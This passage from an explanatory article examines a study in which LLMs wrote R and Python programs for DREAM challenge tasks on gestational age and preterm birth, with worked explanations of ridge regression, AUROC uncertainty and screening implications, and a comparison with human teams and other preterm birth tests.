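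This explains the blood task well, but that task accounts for only three of the seven programs by which R was ahead. The other four came from the bacterial tasks, which did not involve GEO and where GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in R and failed in Python. The languages tied on the placental task, with three working programs each. If the two bacterial tasks share a file, the extra R successes there amount to two files, which could easily be chance.

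*Fisher-R1* (2026), which trained an LLM agent to carry out statistical tests, gives a broader reason for preferring R. R's packages are the accepted standard for many methods in biomedicine, while the Python equivalents are less complete and often have different default settings. This is a good reason to use R for methods such as survival analysis, but it matters less here because Python has excellent packages for ridge regression and other common prediction methods. The best placental result in the study came from a Python program.

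Earlier evidence favored Python. *Do Current Language Models Support Code Intelligence for R Programming Language?* (2024) tested several LLMs on the same short programming problems in R and Python. All of them did worse in R, except one that solved nothing in either language. The two results are compatible because those problems were general exercises that needed no biological data. An LLM can be better at Python in general but better at R for a task that R users have documented thoroughly.

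The study offers suggestive evidence that R worked better than Python. The four successful LLMs produced 12 pairs of R and Python files, matched by LLM and competition. Both languages worked in five pairs, neither worked in two, and only R worked in the other five. If the languages were equally good, the same language would succeed in all five one-sided pairs about 6% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁵). However, these pairs are not fully independent, because in three of them Python failed at the same step of the same task.

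### The repeat runs

To see how much the results depended on chance, Sarwal and colleagues gave o3-mini-high the same prompts three more times. It again completed 87.5% of the tasks. The LLM sometimes used a different method or tuned it differently, so the prediction models were not always the same, and their accuracy varied. For five of the seven tasks completed in the main analysis, the original accuracy matched the average of the three repeats. It was better for one task and worse for the other.

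These runs make it unlikely that o3-mini-high came first through luck alone. They also suggest that its failure on the blood task in Python was not a one-off, since the success rate did not rise. Because the prompt stayed the same, the runs cannot show how much the results depend on its wording.

The researchers did not repeat the runs for any other LLM, so it is unclear whether the four that scored zero were incapable of the tasks or only unreliable. If one of them could write a working program one time in five, and its six files are treated as independent attempts, it would fail all six about 26% of the time ($0.8^6$). With three more rounds, for a total of 24 attempts, the chance of no successes would fall below 1%.

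Small LLMs can gain a lot from extra attempts. In the 2024 comparison of R and Python, StarCoder2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, solved 28.9% of the Python problems with one attempt at each, and 66.46% at least once in ten attempts. Sarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a single attempt is not enough to measure what an LLM can do, and that the smaller local models might have completed some tasks with more runs and different temperatures and seeds.

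## Estimating gestational age from blood and placenta

The best LLM-written program for the blood task only matched the median human team, while the best one for the placenta task beat every team. The errors below are root mean square errors (RMSEs) in weeks.

| Task | Best LLM-written program | Median team | Top team | LLM-written program against top team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 5.42 | 5.4 | 4.5 | Top team better (p < 0.001) |
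| Placenta | 1.12 | 2.5 | 1.24 | LLM-written program better (p = 0.02) |

### The blood task

Sarwal and colleagues give the median team's error to one decimal place, so the best LLM-written program may have matched it. If the median were exactly 5.40 weeks, the two errors would differ by about three hours. The top team's lead was 0.9 weeks, or about six days, which is too large to be due to chance.

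Bálint Ármin Pataki and Istvan Csabai, from a physics department at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest, won both this part of the 2019 competition and the part on preterm birth. According to Tarca and colleagues, they used principal component analysis to combine the activity of 6,106 genes into "meta-genes" and then fitted a ridge regression to those. A meta-gene is a weighted sum of many genes' activity, chosen to capture how the genes rise and fall together. For example, if 200 genes are all active in one type of white blood cell, a single meta-gene can reflect how many of those cells a woman has, and the measurement errors of the 200 genes partly cancel out.

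The meta-genes alone cannot explain the team's lead. Ridge regression on the full set of meta-genes, without rescaling, makes the same predictions as ridge regression on the original genes, because converting to meta-genes only rotates the data and the ridge penalty is the same in every direction. The lead more likely came from the choice of genes, dropping the noisier meta-genes or careful tuning of the penalty.

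The three working LLM-written programs all had the same RMSE, and two of them made identical predictions. A penalised regression has a single best solution for a given data set and penalty, so two programs that use the same method and settings will make the same predictions even if their code differs. LLMs also learn from much the same public code, in which a few standard methods for analysing gene activity data are common.

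The human teams used more varied methods. Among the top 20, some ranked genes by how well each predicted gestational age, some built meta-genes and some picked genes from the literature. Their prediction models included neural networks, random forests and several kinds of penalised regression. Sarwal and colleagues worry that if future competitors rely on LLMs, many will submit the same model, and the organisers will learn less about which approaches work.

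After the competition, Tarca and colleagues built a smaller model from 249 genes, with an RMSE of 5.1 weeks. It was more accurate than the best LLM-written program, but the organisers had the advantage of choosing the genes with a method that follows each woman over time, which the teams could not do.

### What an error of 5.4 weeks means

Always guessing the average age would give an RMSE equal to the standard deviation of the true ages, $\sigma$, and the winning team's results put a ceiling on it. If predicted and true ages have a correlation of $r$, then

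$$\text{RMSE} \ge \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The winning model had an RMSE of 4.5 weeks and a correlation of 0.83, so the standard deviation of gestational age, $\sigma$, is at most $4.5/\sqrt{1-0.83^2}$, or about 8 weeks. It is probably close to that, because the model's errors roughly balanced out overall. Guessing the average for every sample would therefore give an RMSE of about 8 weeks, compared with 5.4 for the best LLM-written program and 4.5 for the winning model. The LLM-written program removed about 54% of the squared error of guessing, and the winning model removed about 68%. The blood samples clearly contain information about gestational age, and the LLM-written programs extracted a good part of it.

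Neither result is accurate enough for dating a pregnancy. An RMSE of 5.4 weeks is 38 days, and if the errors follow a bell curve, about one in three estimates is off by more than that. Counting from the last menstrual period is more accurate, and so is a third-trimester ultrasound, the least accurate kind of scan, which is off by 21 to 30 days.

The winning model overestimated the age of first-trimester samples by 3.7 weeks on average and underestimated third-trimester samples by about 2 weeks, while its average error in the second trimester was 0.6 weeks. Tarca and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to the larger number of second-trimester samples in the training set. Penalised models also tend to err this way. When the features are only weakly informative, the penalty keeps estimates near the average age in the training set, so early samples look older and late samples look younger.

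Estimates of gestational age did not have noticeably larger errors for complicated pregnancies than for normal ones. This is encouraging for a possible blood test, because women with complications are among those who most need an accurate estimate.

No blood model could have beaten ultrasound on this test, because the "true" ages themselves came from menstrual dates and early scans. Any disagreement with a scan counted as the model's error, even when the scan was wrong. Tarca and colleagues therefore refitted the winning method to predict the time left until delivery, which they could observe directly. They used only women who went into labour spontaneously at term, 18 for training and 11 for testing.

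The refitted model used third-trimester blood samples to predict the delivery date to within a week for 5 of the 11 women (45%). The standard method, which assumes delivery at 40 weeks, is that accurate about 55% of the time. In a group of 11, the difference is one woman. The blood model also had the advantage of later data, since the standard method relied on scans from the first or second trimester.

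Tarca and colleagues then applied a model trained on spontaneous term births to 71 women who gave birth preterm. These women delivered at 34 weeks on average, compared with 39 weeks for the women with term births. If the model detected only gestational age, it should have overestimated their time to delivery by about five weeks. It overestimated by 2.3 weeks, which suggests that gene activity in blood also reflects approaching labour.

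### DNA methylation and the placental clock

A placental clock estimates gestational age from methyl groups attached to cytosine, one of the four building blocks of DNA. These groups occur mainly at CpG sites, where cytosine is directly followed by guanine, another building block. *Navigating the epigenetic landscape of gestational age* (Haftorn, Jugessur and Bohlin, 2026) reviews studies that link thousands of these sites to gestational age. At several of them, methylation in both newborns' blood and the placenta changes almost linearly as pregnancy advances.

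Such a change can occur because individual cells gain or lose methyl groups as they develop, or because the mix of cell types in the tissue shifts. A placental sample contains many kinds of cell, each with its own methylation pattern, so its readings can change even if methylation within each cell stays the same.

To build a placental clock, researchers measure methylation in placentas of known age and fit a penalised regression, often one that keeps only the most useful sites. They choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation and then test the finished clock on other placentas. The clocks have grown a great deal since 2017:

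| Clock | Placentas used to build it | DNA sites used |
|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues, 2017 | 85 | 62 |
| Lee and colleagues, 2019 | 1,102 | 558 |
| Winning team, 2024 competition | 1,842, including 100 for validation | 10,433 |
| Best LLM-written program | 1,842 | about 360,000 |

Clocks made for other tissues do not work on the placenta. Haftorn and colleagues report that clocks based on umbilical cord blood give inaccurate ages for placental samples. In one study that measured both tissues from the same pregnancies, a placenta that looked old for its age did not usually come with cord blood that also looked old.

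Researchers already use placental clocks in several ways. *The application of epiphenotyping approaches to DNA methylation array studies* recommends comparing a clock's estimate with the recorded gestational age to catch sample mix-ups, and describes using the estimate when no age was recorded. *The impact of metformin on placental ageing in humans and mice* used a clock to compare placentas from 51 women with obesity who had taken metformin during pregnancy with placentas from 52 who had taken a placebo, and found no sign of a difference in ageing.

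A clock that is accurate overall can still be inaccurate for the cases that matter most, such as extremely preterm births. The main 2019 clock had a correlation of 0.99 with true age and a median absolute error of 0.96 weeks in its own test set. *Prenatal Exposure to Metals Is Associated with Placental Decelerated Epigenetic Gestational Age* applied it to placentas from extremely preterm births and found a correlation of 0.59 and a median absolute error of about two weeks. The narrow range of ages explains some of the fall in correlation but not the doubling of the error.

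### How ridge regression works

The best LLM-written program for the placenta came from GPT-4o and used ridge regression on the methylation features alone. Let $X$ be a table with one row for each of the $n$ placentas and one column for each of the $p$ features, and let $y$ be the list of gestational ages. Subtracting the average from each column and from the ages removes the need for a constant term. Ridge regression then chooses the weights $b$ that minimise

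$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i-\sum_{j=1}^{p}x_{ij}b_j\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}b_j^2$$

The first term is the squared error on the training set. The second is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. When $\lambda$ is zero, this is ordinary linear regression. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and every prediction moves towards the average age.

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(X'X+\lambda I)b=X'y$, where $X'$ is $X$ with its rows and columns swapped and $I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The solution is

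$$b=(X'X+\lambda I)^{-1}X'y$$

Ordinary regression requires the inverse of $X'X$, which does not exist when features outnumber samples. Many different sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly. Adding $\lambda$ to the diagonal makes the matrix invertible, so there is exactly one solution.

#### A worked example

Suppose three placentas differ from the average gestational age by $y=(-2,0,2)$ weeks, and one feature has the values $x=(-1,0,1)$. Then $x'x=2$ and $x'y=4$. Ordinary regression gives a weight of 4/2 = 2, which fits perfectly. Ridge regression with $\lambda=1$ gives a weight of 4/(2 + 1) = 1.33, so it predicts that the youngest and oldest placentas are 1.33 weeks from the average instead of 2.

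Now add a second feature identical to the first. Ordinary regression can no longer choose. Weights of 2 and 0 fit perfectly, and so do weights of 1,002 and −1,000, which would produce absurd predictions for a new placenta if the two features differed even slightly. For ridge regression, the equations are

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\2&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}b_1\\b_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4\\4\end{pmatrix}$$

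and the solution is 0.8 for each feature. The penalty favours an even split because it squares the weights. Two weights of 0.8 cost 1.28, while a single weight of 1.6 would cost 2.56.

The combined weight is now 1.6, closer to the perfect fit of 2 than the 1.33 from one feature. With 100 identical features, each weight would be about 0.02 and the total 1.99. Ridge regression therefore shrinks a signal shared by many features much less than a signal found in only one. This suits methylation data, where many sites change together as the placenta ages. In real data, each site also has its own measurement error, and spreading the weight over many sites averages out those errors.

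#### Avoiding the enormous matrix

With about 360,000 features, $X'X+\lambda I$ has 360,000 rows and 360,000 columns. At the usual eight bytes per number, it would take up about a terabyte, roughly four times the memory of the computer that ran the programs. There is a way round this, because

$$X'(XX'+\lambda I)=(X'X+\lambda I)X'$$

Multiplying both sides by the two inverses turns the solution into

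$$b=X'(XX'+\lambda I)^{-1}y$$

The matrix to invert now has one row and one column per placenta, so with 1,842 placentas it takes up about 27 megabytes. The answer is exactly the same. In the worked example, the matrix would stay 3 × 3 whether there were one feature or a million.

In this form, each entry of $XX'$ measures how similar two placentas are across all their sites. The model estimates a new placenta's age by comparing it with every placenta in the training set and combining their known ages according to those similarities.

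Sarwal and colleagues write that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 produced different versions of ridge regression for this task, but that the two programs gave identical predictions. These statements can both be true, because programs that use different ridge regression formulas with the same $\lambda$ will give the same answer.

### The winning team's method

Sarwal and colleagues describe the top team's model as a series of random forests, each using thousands of methylation features, supplemented by clinical information such as pregnancy complications. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts samples into groups by yes-no questions, such as whether methylation at one site is above 0.4. Its prediction for a new sample is the average gestational age of the training samples in the same group.

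The team's own documents suggest that the winning model was probably linear, not a random forest. *rplec* (2025), the preprint about the team's software, calls the method "elastic regression", which presumably means elastic net, a relative of ridge regression. The software's manual, *Placental Epigenetic Clock to Estimate Aging by DNA Methylation*, lists an intercept and a set of coefficients for every part of the model, which a random forest would not have. The preprint's test error of 1.245 weeks matches the top team's 1.24, so it almost certainly describes the same entry. A later version of *rplec* mentions simplifying the model into "a simple additive operation", which leaves some room for a more complicated original. But it also attributes the small differences between the original and simplified versions to the way Python and R handle decimals, which makes sense only if both versions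 did essentially the same calculation.

The elastic net differs from ridge regression in its penalty, which van Bömmel and colleagues, another team in the competition, write as

$$\lambda\Big[\alpha\sum_j|b_j|+(1-\alpha)\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j b_j^2\Big]$$

The penalty uses only the squared weights when $\alpha=0$, which is ridge regression, and only their absolute values when $\alpha=1$, which is the lasso. The absolute-value part sets many weights to exactly zero, which is why the 2019 clock uses only 558 sites.

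Whatever the fitting method, both accounts agree that the winning model had several stages. Its estimate is a sum:

$$\text{estimated age}=\text{normal age}+\text{correction for condition}+\text{correction for stage of pregnancy}$$

1. The first stage estimates the age from methylation as though the pregnancy were normal.
2. The second predicts whether the placenta came from a pregnancy with any of 13 conditions or outcomes, including pre-eclampsia, restricted growth, diabetes in pregnancy and miscarriage, and corrects the age accordingly.
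3. The third makes a further correction that depends on whether the estimate so far is preterm, at term before the due date or past the due date.

There are 31 submodels in total. The team trained the second stage on the public clinical information but had no diagnoses for the test placentas, so the model had to predict them from methylation. The manual's numbers fit this account, since the model has 10,446 possible predictors, 13 more than its 10,433 DNA sites.

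### Why the simpler model may have won

Sarwal and colleagues attribute this result to efficient software for high-dimensional methods such as ridge regression. That explains how the program could handle 360,000 features, but not why it predicted better than a model with 10,433. It does not settle the choice of method either. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also wrote working R programs for the placenta, but by the study's scoring these were less accurate than their Python programs.

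One likely reason is that a straight line fits the data well. If methylation at many sites changes steadily with gestational age, a weighted sum can estimate age closely, and a more flexible method can add little. Van Bömmel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the same competition, where a simple elastic net worked better for them than a Gaussian process, which can fit curves. If the winning team did use random forests, they would have been at a disadvantage because a forest approximates a steady trend in steps and cannot predict an age outside the range in its training set. It therefore tends to be less accurate at both ends of pregnancy.

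Discarding sites may also have made the human teams' models less accurate. Van Bömmel and colleagues reduced the data to 434 sites in 176 clusters, and their model had an RMSE of 2.65 weeks on the public data. The median team's RMSE on the test set was close to that, at 2.5 weeks, although errors from different samples are not strictly comparable. The LLM-written ridge regression kept all of the hundreds of thousands of sites, and sites that are nearly useless alone can each still improve an estimate slightly.

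The winning team's corrections for pregnancy complications were also risky. Some of the 13 conditions, such as anencephaly (in which most of the baby's brain fails to form), are rare, so a submodel for them has few training examples. The public data also came from many separate studies, and a study of one complication will have its own patients and laboratory methods. A submodel could easily fit the laboratory's effect on the readings instead of the disease's effect. Its correction would then make the estimates worse for placentas from a new laboratory, like those in the test set.

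These explanations are guesses, because nobody has published a test that removes the winning model's stages one at a time or fits both methods to the same sites. The model won by 0.12 weeks, or about 20 hours, and one narrow win is weak evidence that LLMs are better at this work than people.

### The organisers' clock and the uses of accuracy

After the competition, the organisers built their own clock. *Placental DNA methylation in normal and complicated pregnancies* (2025), the public record of the test data, reports a mean absolute error of 1.04 weeks for that clock and 0.99 weeks for the top team's. These figures cannot be compared directly with the LLM-written program's 1.12 weeks, which is an RMSE. Sarwal and colleagues do not give the program's mean absolute error, but it was presumably below 0.99 weeks, since their significance test compared absolute errors and favoured the program.

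The error reported for the 2019 clock is similarly unclear. DREAM Challenges gives it as a mean of 0.96 weeks, while Haftorn and colleagues give the same figure as a median. A median is unaffected by the size of the worst errors and is usually lower than the mean, so a median of 0.96 weeks would not show that the 2019 clock was more accurate than the 2024 winner.

A mean absolute error of 0.99 weeks is about 7 days. *Machine Learning Estimation of Gestational Age at Delivery* found that guessing the average gestational age for every birth in one US health system was off by 12.3 days on average. That method would probably do worse on the placental test set because it included many complicated pregnancies.

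Errors in the recorded ages also limit how accurate any clock can appear. Haftorn and colleagues describe a clock for newborns' blood that its developers fitted separately to ultrasound dates and menstrual dates. It explained 66% of the variation in the ultrasound dates but only 50% in the menstrual dates, probably because menstrual dates are less precise.

The clock with the lowest error is not necessarily the best one for research, either. Researchers look for signs of disease in the gap between the clock's estimate and the recorded age, and a clock that always reproduced the recorded age would leave no gap to study. A clock that pulls its estimates towards the average makes early placentas look too old. Women with preterm pre-eclampsia deliver early, so such a clock would show accelerated ageing in their placentas even if there were none. This may explain the artefacts that the organisers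 suspect in earlier studies.

The organisers report that the new models are more evenly accurate across pregnancy than the older clocks. Using these and earlier clocks, they found that boys born at term tended to have lower birthweights if their placentas looked too old. By the organisers' own clock, each extra week of apparent placental age was associated with a birthweight about 10 percentiles lower. Among preterm births the pattern reversed, and babies whose placentas looked older were less likely to be small for their gestational age. Sarwal and colleagues did not test whether the LLM-written model's errors show any such pattern.

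## Predicting preterm birth from vaginal bacteria

On the two tasks that involve predicting preterm birth, the best LLM-written programs did little better than guessing, and the median human team did no better. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Task | Best LLM-written program | Median team | Top team | LLM-written program against top team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
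| Preterm birth | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.68 | No significant difference (p = 0.08) |
| Early preterm birth | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.92 | Top team better (p = 0.008) |

The competition's test set included 60 women who gave birth preterm and 88 who gave birth at term, which makes 5,280 pairs of one preterm and one term case. A program with an AUROC of 0.57 gives the preterm case the higher risk score in about 3,010 of those pairs, compared with 2,640 on average for random guessing. No LLM-written program in the study predicted preterm birth accurately, although according to the headline of Gadye's news release, AI bots "accurately" analyse data to predict it.

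### How much the scores could vary by chance

The size of the test set gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. With $m$ cases, $n$ non-cases and an AUROC of $A$, a common approximation for the standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(m-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{mn}}$$

Here $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ approximates the chance that two random cases both score above one random non-case, and $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$ approximates the chance that one random case scores above two random non-cases.

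For preterm birth, with 60 cases and 88 non-cases, the standard error is 0.048, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.57 runs from about 0.48 to 0.66. For early preterm birth, with 13 cases and 135 non-cases, the standard error is 0.086, and the interval around 0.59 runs from about 0.42 to 0.76. These intervals are estimates rather than the study's own, and they assume that Sarwal and colleagues used the whole test set. Both intervals include 0.5, so the programs may have been no better than guessing.

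The published p values can be used to check these estimates. On the preterm task, a p value of 0.08 for a gap of 0.11 implies a standard error of about 0.063 for the gap. The formula gives a similar 0.067 if the two models' errors are independent. On the early preterm task, a p value of 0.008 for a gap of 0.33 implies a standard error of about 0.12, compared with 0.10 from the formula. The interval around 0.59 may therefore be even wider than estimated, perhaps because the researchers had fewer than 13 early cases to score.

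The p value of 0.08 is compatible with anything from a tie to a lead of about 0.23 for the top team's model, so it does not show that the LLM-written program was as good. For early preterm birth, the same reasoning puts the top team's lead between 0.09 and 0.57.

The top team's score on the preterm task is probably partly due to luck, because it is the best of about 140 entries. If every entry had a true AUROC of 0.58 and their errors were independent, the best would still score about 0.71. This calculation overstates the effect of luck, since all the entries were tested on the same women and their errors would partly coincide. Even so, the top team's true lead over the median team and the LLM-written programs may be smaller than 0.1.

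Luck is a weaker explanation for the early preterm birth scores. The same calculation gives a best score of about 0.80, and at least eight teams' models scored higher. However, the models were all tested on the same 13 cases, so they would all have benefited if those women happened to be easy to identify.

### How the leading teams made their predictions

Nearly all of the best models in the competition were random forests or other combinations of decision trees. The team from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which won the preterm task, used LightGBM, a program that builds trees one after another so that each corrects some of the errors of those before it. *Microbiome preterm birth DREAM challenge* describes its method:

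1. Drop samples taken after week 32, along with rare bacteria. This left 1,991 features per sample.
2. Replace each bacterium's count with the logarithm of its ratio to the sample's (geometric) average. Raw shares always add up to 100%, so growth in one bacterium makes all the others appear to shrink. Ratios reduce this problem.
3. Fit one model to all nine training studies and another to a single study that had read far more DNA per sample than the rest. For a new sample, a third model decides how much weight each of the two receives, based on the week of sampling and the amount of DNA read.
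4. Combine all of a woman's samples into one score, with more weight on later samples.

The last step combines each woman's sample scores into a weighted average. The team reasoned that samples taken closer to delivery should count for more, so each sample's weight is its week divided by the sum of the weeks. For example, if a woman gave samples in weeks 10, 20 and 30, and the model scored them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the weights would be 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Her final score would be 0.43, compared with a plain average of 0.37.

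The second-placed team, AI4knowledgeLAB, averaged three random forests, each of which used the bacterial groups at a different level of detail. Because preterm cases were scarce, the team added artificial ones to the training data using SMOTE, which creates a new case at a point between two similar real ones. The team's AUROC was 0.64.

By contrast, the winning model for early preterm birth was simple. The Techtmann lab at Michigan Technological University fitted a random forest with the default settings of scikit-learn, a standard Python package. The lab did not select features or tune the model, and its members thought this simplicity had kept the model from fitting quirks of the training data. The runner-up, team KBJ, selected features carefully and combined five algorithms, reaching an AUROC of 0.84.

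The gap between 0.59 and 0.92 is unlikely to come from the human team's skill at modelling, because any of the four successful LLMs could have written a default random forest. A more likely cause is the extra features and repeated samples that the LLM-written programs lacked. These were not enough by themselves, since the median human team also had access to them and scored 0.58.

### What the models relied on

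Two of the extra inputs summarise a whole bacterial community in a single number or label. Diversity measures describe how many kinds of bacteria a sample contains and how evenly they share it. One of the seven that teams received was the Shannon index,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of bacterium $i$. Four equally common bacteria give an index of 1.39. If one of the four makes up 97% of the sample and the others 1% each, the index is only 0.17.

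The other summary is the community state type, which a program called VALENCIA assigns by matching each sample to the closest of a set of typical vaginal communities. Many healthy communities consist mostly of one species of *Lactobacillus*. Earlier studies had found that diverse communities, or communities in which *Lactobacillus* did not dominate, were more common among women who gave birth preterm.

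To see which inputs mattered, the organisers reran 11 of the best models, three for preterm birth and eight for early preterm birth, after shuffling one table of features at a time among the samples. Shuffling the community types changed the predictions of ten models, as did shuffling the phylotypes (groups of closely related bacteria). Shuffling the diversity measures changed the predictions of nine. The organisers counted any change in the predictions, whether or not the model became less accurate, so the test shows which inputs the models used but not how much each one helped.

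Six of the models for early preterm birth used the finest grouping of bacteria, and 32 phylotypes affected the predictions of all six. Four of these phylotypes resembled *Lactobacillus crispatus* and three resembled *Gardnerella vaginalis*, so the models may have used differences between strains within a species. However, one team had comparable accuracy with only a coarser set of phylotypes, so the finest grouping was not essential.

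The Techtmann lab listed two non-bacterial features, the woman's race and the week of sampling, among the most important in its model. Race may stand in for differences in income, stress or medical care, so a model that uses it is not purely a test of the microbiome.

A model could also learn from the week when samples were taken instead of from their contents. To check this, the organisers withheld the week from the top two models on each task. The AUROC stayed at 0.69 for the Wisconsin model and fell from 0.87 to 0.84 for the Techtmann lab's, from 0.84 to 0.82 for KBJ's and from 0.64 to 0.60 for AI4knowledgeLAB's. Timing therefore explains little of the leading models' performance.

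The same check showed that, without the week of sampling, the Techtmann lab's model classified no women as likely to deliver early. It missed all the early preterm cases, even though 91% of its classifications were correct. Its AUROC stayed high because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on whether they reach the cut-off for a positive result. A clinic would need a lower cut-off and would have to check it on new patients.

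The organisers suggest that early preterm birth is easier to predict because it more often involves bacteria that spread from the vagina into the womb and infect the amniotic fluid. That is plausible, and several independent teams did better on the early task than on the general one. But the LLM-written programs did hardly any better on the early task and the median team did no better, so if there is a strong bacterial signal of early preterm birth, finding it requires the right inputs and method.

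Such predictions can be unstable. The organisers cite an earlier analysis of 12 vaginal microbiome datasets in which a random forest's AUROC ranged from 0.28 to 0.79. A score of 0.28 is much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and means the model usually ranked term cases above preterm ones.

### Combining the teams' models

After the competition, the organisers averaged the predictions of several teams. Different models make partly different mistakes, so an average can be more accurate than any single model in it. The organisers tried three combinations: the top two models, all the models that were statistically close to the winner, and all the models in the competition. The second combination did best, with an AUROC of 0.74 for preterm birth and 0.91 for early preterm birth.

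These scores are probably a little too high. The teams had not seen the test data, but the organisers used the test results to decide which models were close to the winner, then scored the combination on the same women. A fair test of the combination would need a third group of women.

### Two scores for the same winner

The competition paper reports an AUROC of 0.87 for the early-preterm winner, while Sarwal and colleagues report 0.92 for the top team. Neither paper explains the difference.

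The 0.87 is an average over 1,000 resampled test sets, but such an average is normally very close to the ordinary AUROC, so resampling is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.05. Sarwal and colleagues also don't seem to have used the combined model. Its 0.91 is close to the 0.92 they reported, but if they had used it, they should also have reported about 0.74 for preterm birth instead of 0.68.

More likely, they recalculated the score on a slightly different set of women. Their significance test compares two models on the same women, so they needed predictions from both models for each one. With so few early preterm births, a small change in the set is enough to explain the difference. If the original score was 0.868 with 13 cases, removing one case that the model had ranked above only a quarter of the non-cases would raise it to 0.92.

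The 2025 correction, which removed 12 people who were also in the training data, could have caused such a change, though it would more likely lower the score. By either figure, the winner scored far higher than the best LLM-written program.

### What the scores would mean for screening

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 pregnant women, of whom 110 will give birth preterm. It sets the cut-off so that 10% of the 890 women who will give birth at term get a false alarm, which is 89 women. The number of preterm births the test finds then depends on how the scores are distributed. A common assumption is that they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) in both groups, with the same spread. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

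$$d=\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

and the share of preterm births found is $\Phi(d-1.28)$. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$, $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse, and 1.28 is the cut-off that 10% of the term group exceeds. With an AUROC of 0.57, $d$ is 0.25 and the share is 15%, or about 17 women.

| Model | AUROC | Preterm births found, out of 110 | False alarms | Share of flagged women who give birth preterm |
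|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 11 | 89 | 11% |
| Best LLM-written program | 0.57 | 17 | 89 | 16% |
| Top team | 0.68 | 29 | 89 | 25% |
| Combined teams | 0.74 | 39 | 89 | 30% |

The best LLM-written program would thus find six more women than picking at random, and miss 93. The top team's model would miss 81.

Assuming that model scores are normally distributed may slightly underestimate the share of preterm births a model can identify. In the organisers' check without the week of sampling, the Wisconsin model identified 42% of preterm births with a false-alarm rate of 12.5%. Under the normal assumption, a model with the same AUROC, 0.69, would identify 33%. The difference is about five women among the 60 preterm cases.

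Early preterm birth is rarer, so even a good model raises many false alarms. About 16 of the 1,000 women would deliver before 32 weeks. At the same 10% false-alarm rate, the best LLM-written program would find 3 of them, and the top team's model would find 10 if its AUROC is 0.87 or 12 if it is 0.92. Each would also raise 98 false alarms. Even at the higher AUROC, only about one in nine of the women flagged by the top team's model would deliver before 32 weeks.

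Such a model could still help researchers. The organisers call their models "shovel ready" for clinical trials and propose using them to recruit women for trials of preventive treatments. A trial needs fewer women to detect whether a treatment works if 25% of the participants, rather than 11%, would give birth preterm without it. A model with an AUROC of 0.57 would raise the share only to 16%. The organisers also acknowledge that the models need testing on women recruited for the purpose and sampled on a fixed schedule.

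### Other tests for preterm birth

Several tests reported in 2025 and 2026 have higher AUROCs than the LLM-written programs. However, they use different measurements and were evaluated on different groups of women, and some have not been checked on an independent test set.

The closest comparison is a study of vaginal bacteria by McKee, Bassis and colleagues, which used data from ECHO, a research programme that combines groups of US mothers and children. According to the Biocodex Microbiota Institute, a company-run site, a model that used both bacterial data and facts about the mother had an AUROC of 0.77. That is higher than the DREAM teams' combined score for preterm birth, and it supports the idea that bacterial data predict preterm birth better alongside other information than alone.

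Researchers led by the Chinese company BGI Genomics reported an AUROC of 0.89 for GeneLLM, a blood test that analyses loose fragments of DNA and RNA in the mother's plasma. Its language model analyses the genetic data directly, whereas the LLMs in the preterm birth study only wrote code. LabMedica's *Multi-Omics AI Model Improves Preterm Birth Prediction Accuracy* (2025) describes the work as a nested case-control study of 682 women, a design in which researchers follow a large group through pregnancy, then compare the women who had the outcome with a selection of those who did not. This saves laboratory work, but the researchers choose the share of preterm births in the sample, so the share of positive results that are correct does not apply to patients in a clinic.

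LabMedica mentions no test of GeneLLM on an outside group of women. It also wrongly reports the AUROC of 0.89 as "nearly 90%" accuracy. Under the assumptions of the screening example, a test with that AUROC would find about 74 of the 110 preterm births and raise 89 false alarms, so fewer than half of the women it flagged would give birth preterm.

A German and American team had a more modest result. *Immunological maladaptation preceding spontaneous preterm birth in human pregnancies* (Stelzer, Gillard and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 women in Hamburg who had a spontaneous preterm birth with 46 who gave birth at term. The researchers took blood in each trimester, measured proteins and exposed immune cells to substances that mimic infection or stress. Their model, tested on each woman in turn after training on the others, had an AUROC of 0.70 (95% interval 0.57 to 0.83). That is about as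 good as the top DREAM team's model on the preterm task, though the women in Hamburg were at lower risk and the researchers had excluded many medical causes of early delivery.

The Hamburg model uses samples from all three trimesters, so it could not serve as an early warning in its present form. The immune response to a stress-like stimulus was informative in the first two trimesters, but the inflammatory signals mattered mainly in the third. Stelzer and colleagues also tested the model on a public data set and found an AUROC of 0.92. Models usually score lower on outside data, so a rise this large more likely reflects chance or an easier comparison than the model's true accuracy. The researchers call for validation in a larger group.

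A simpler blood test has been validated more broadly. It measures three proteins linked to the placenta: GPX3, NID1 and PAPPA2. According to March of Dimes' *PRC Doctors Create Preterm Birth Blood Test* (2026), Stanford researchers chose these from 21 candidates using samples from 25 women in Alabama, then tested the combination on 456 women in three other groups, one from Stanford and two from China. The test was predictive in all three, and there were signs that it worked as early as the fifth week, although few samples came from that stage. March of Dimes, a US non-profit whose research centre developed the test, calls its accuracy promising but gives no AUROC, so the test can't be compared directly with the bacterial models.

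### A cautionary tale about gene activity

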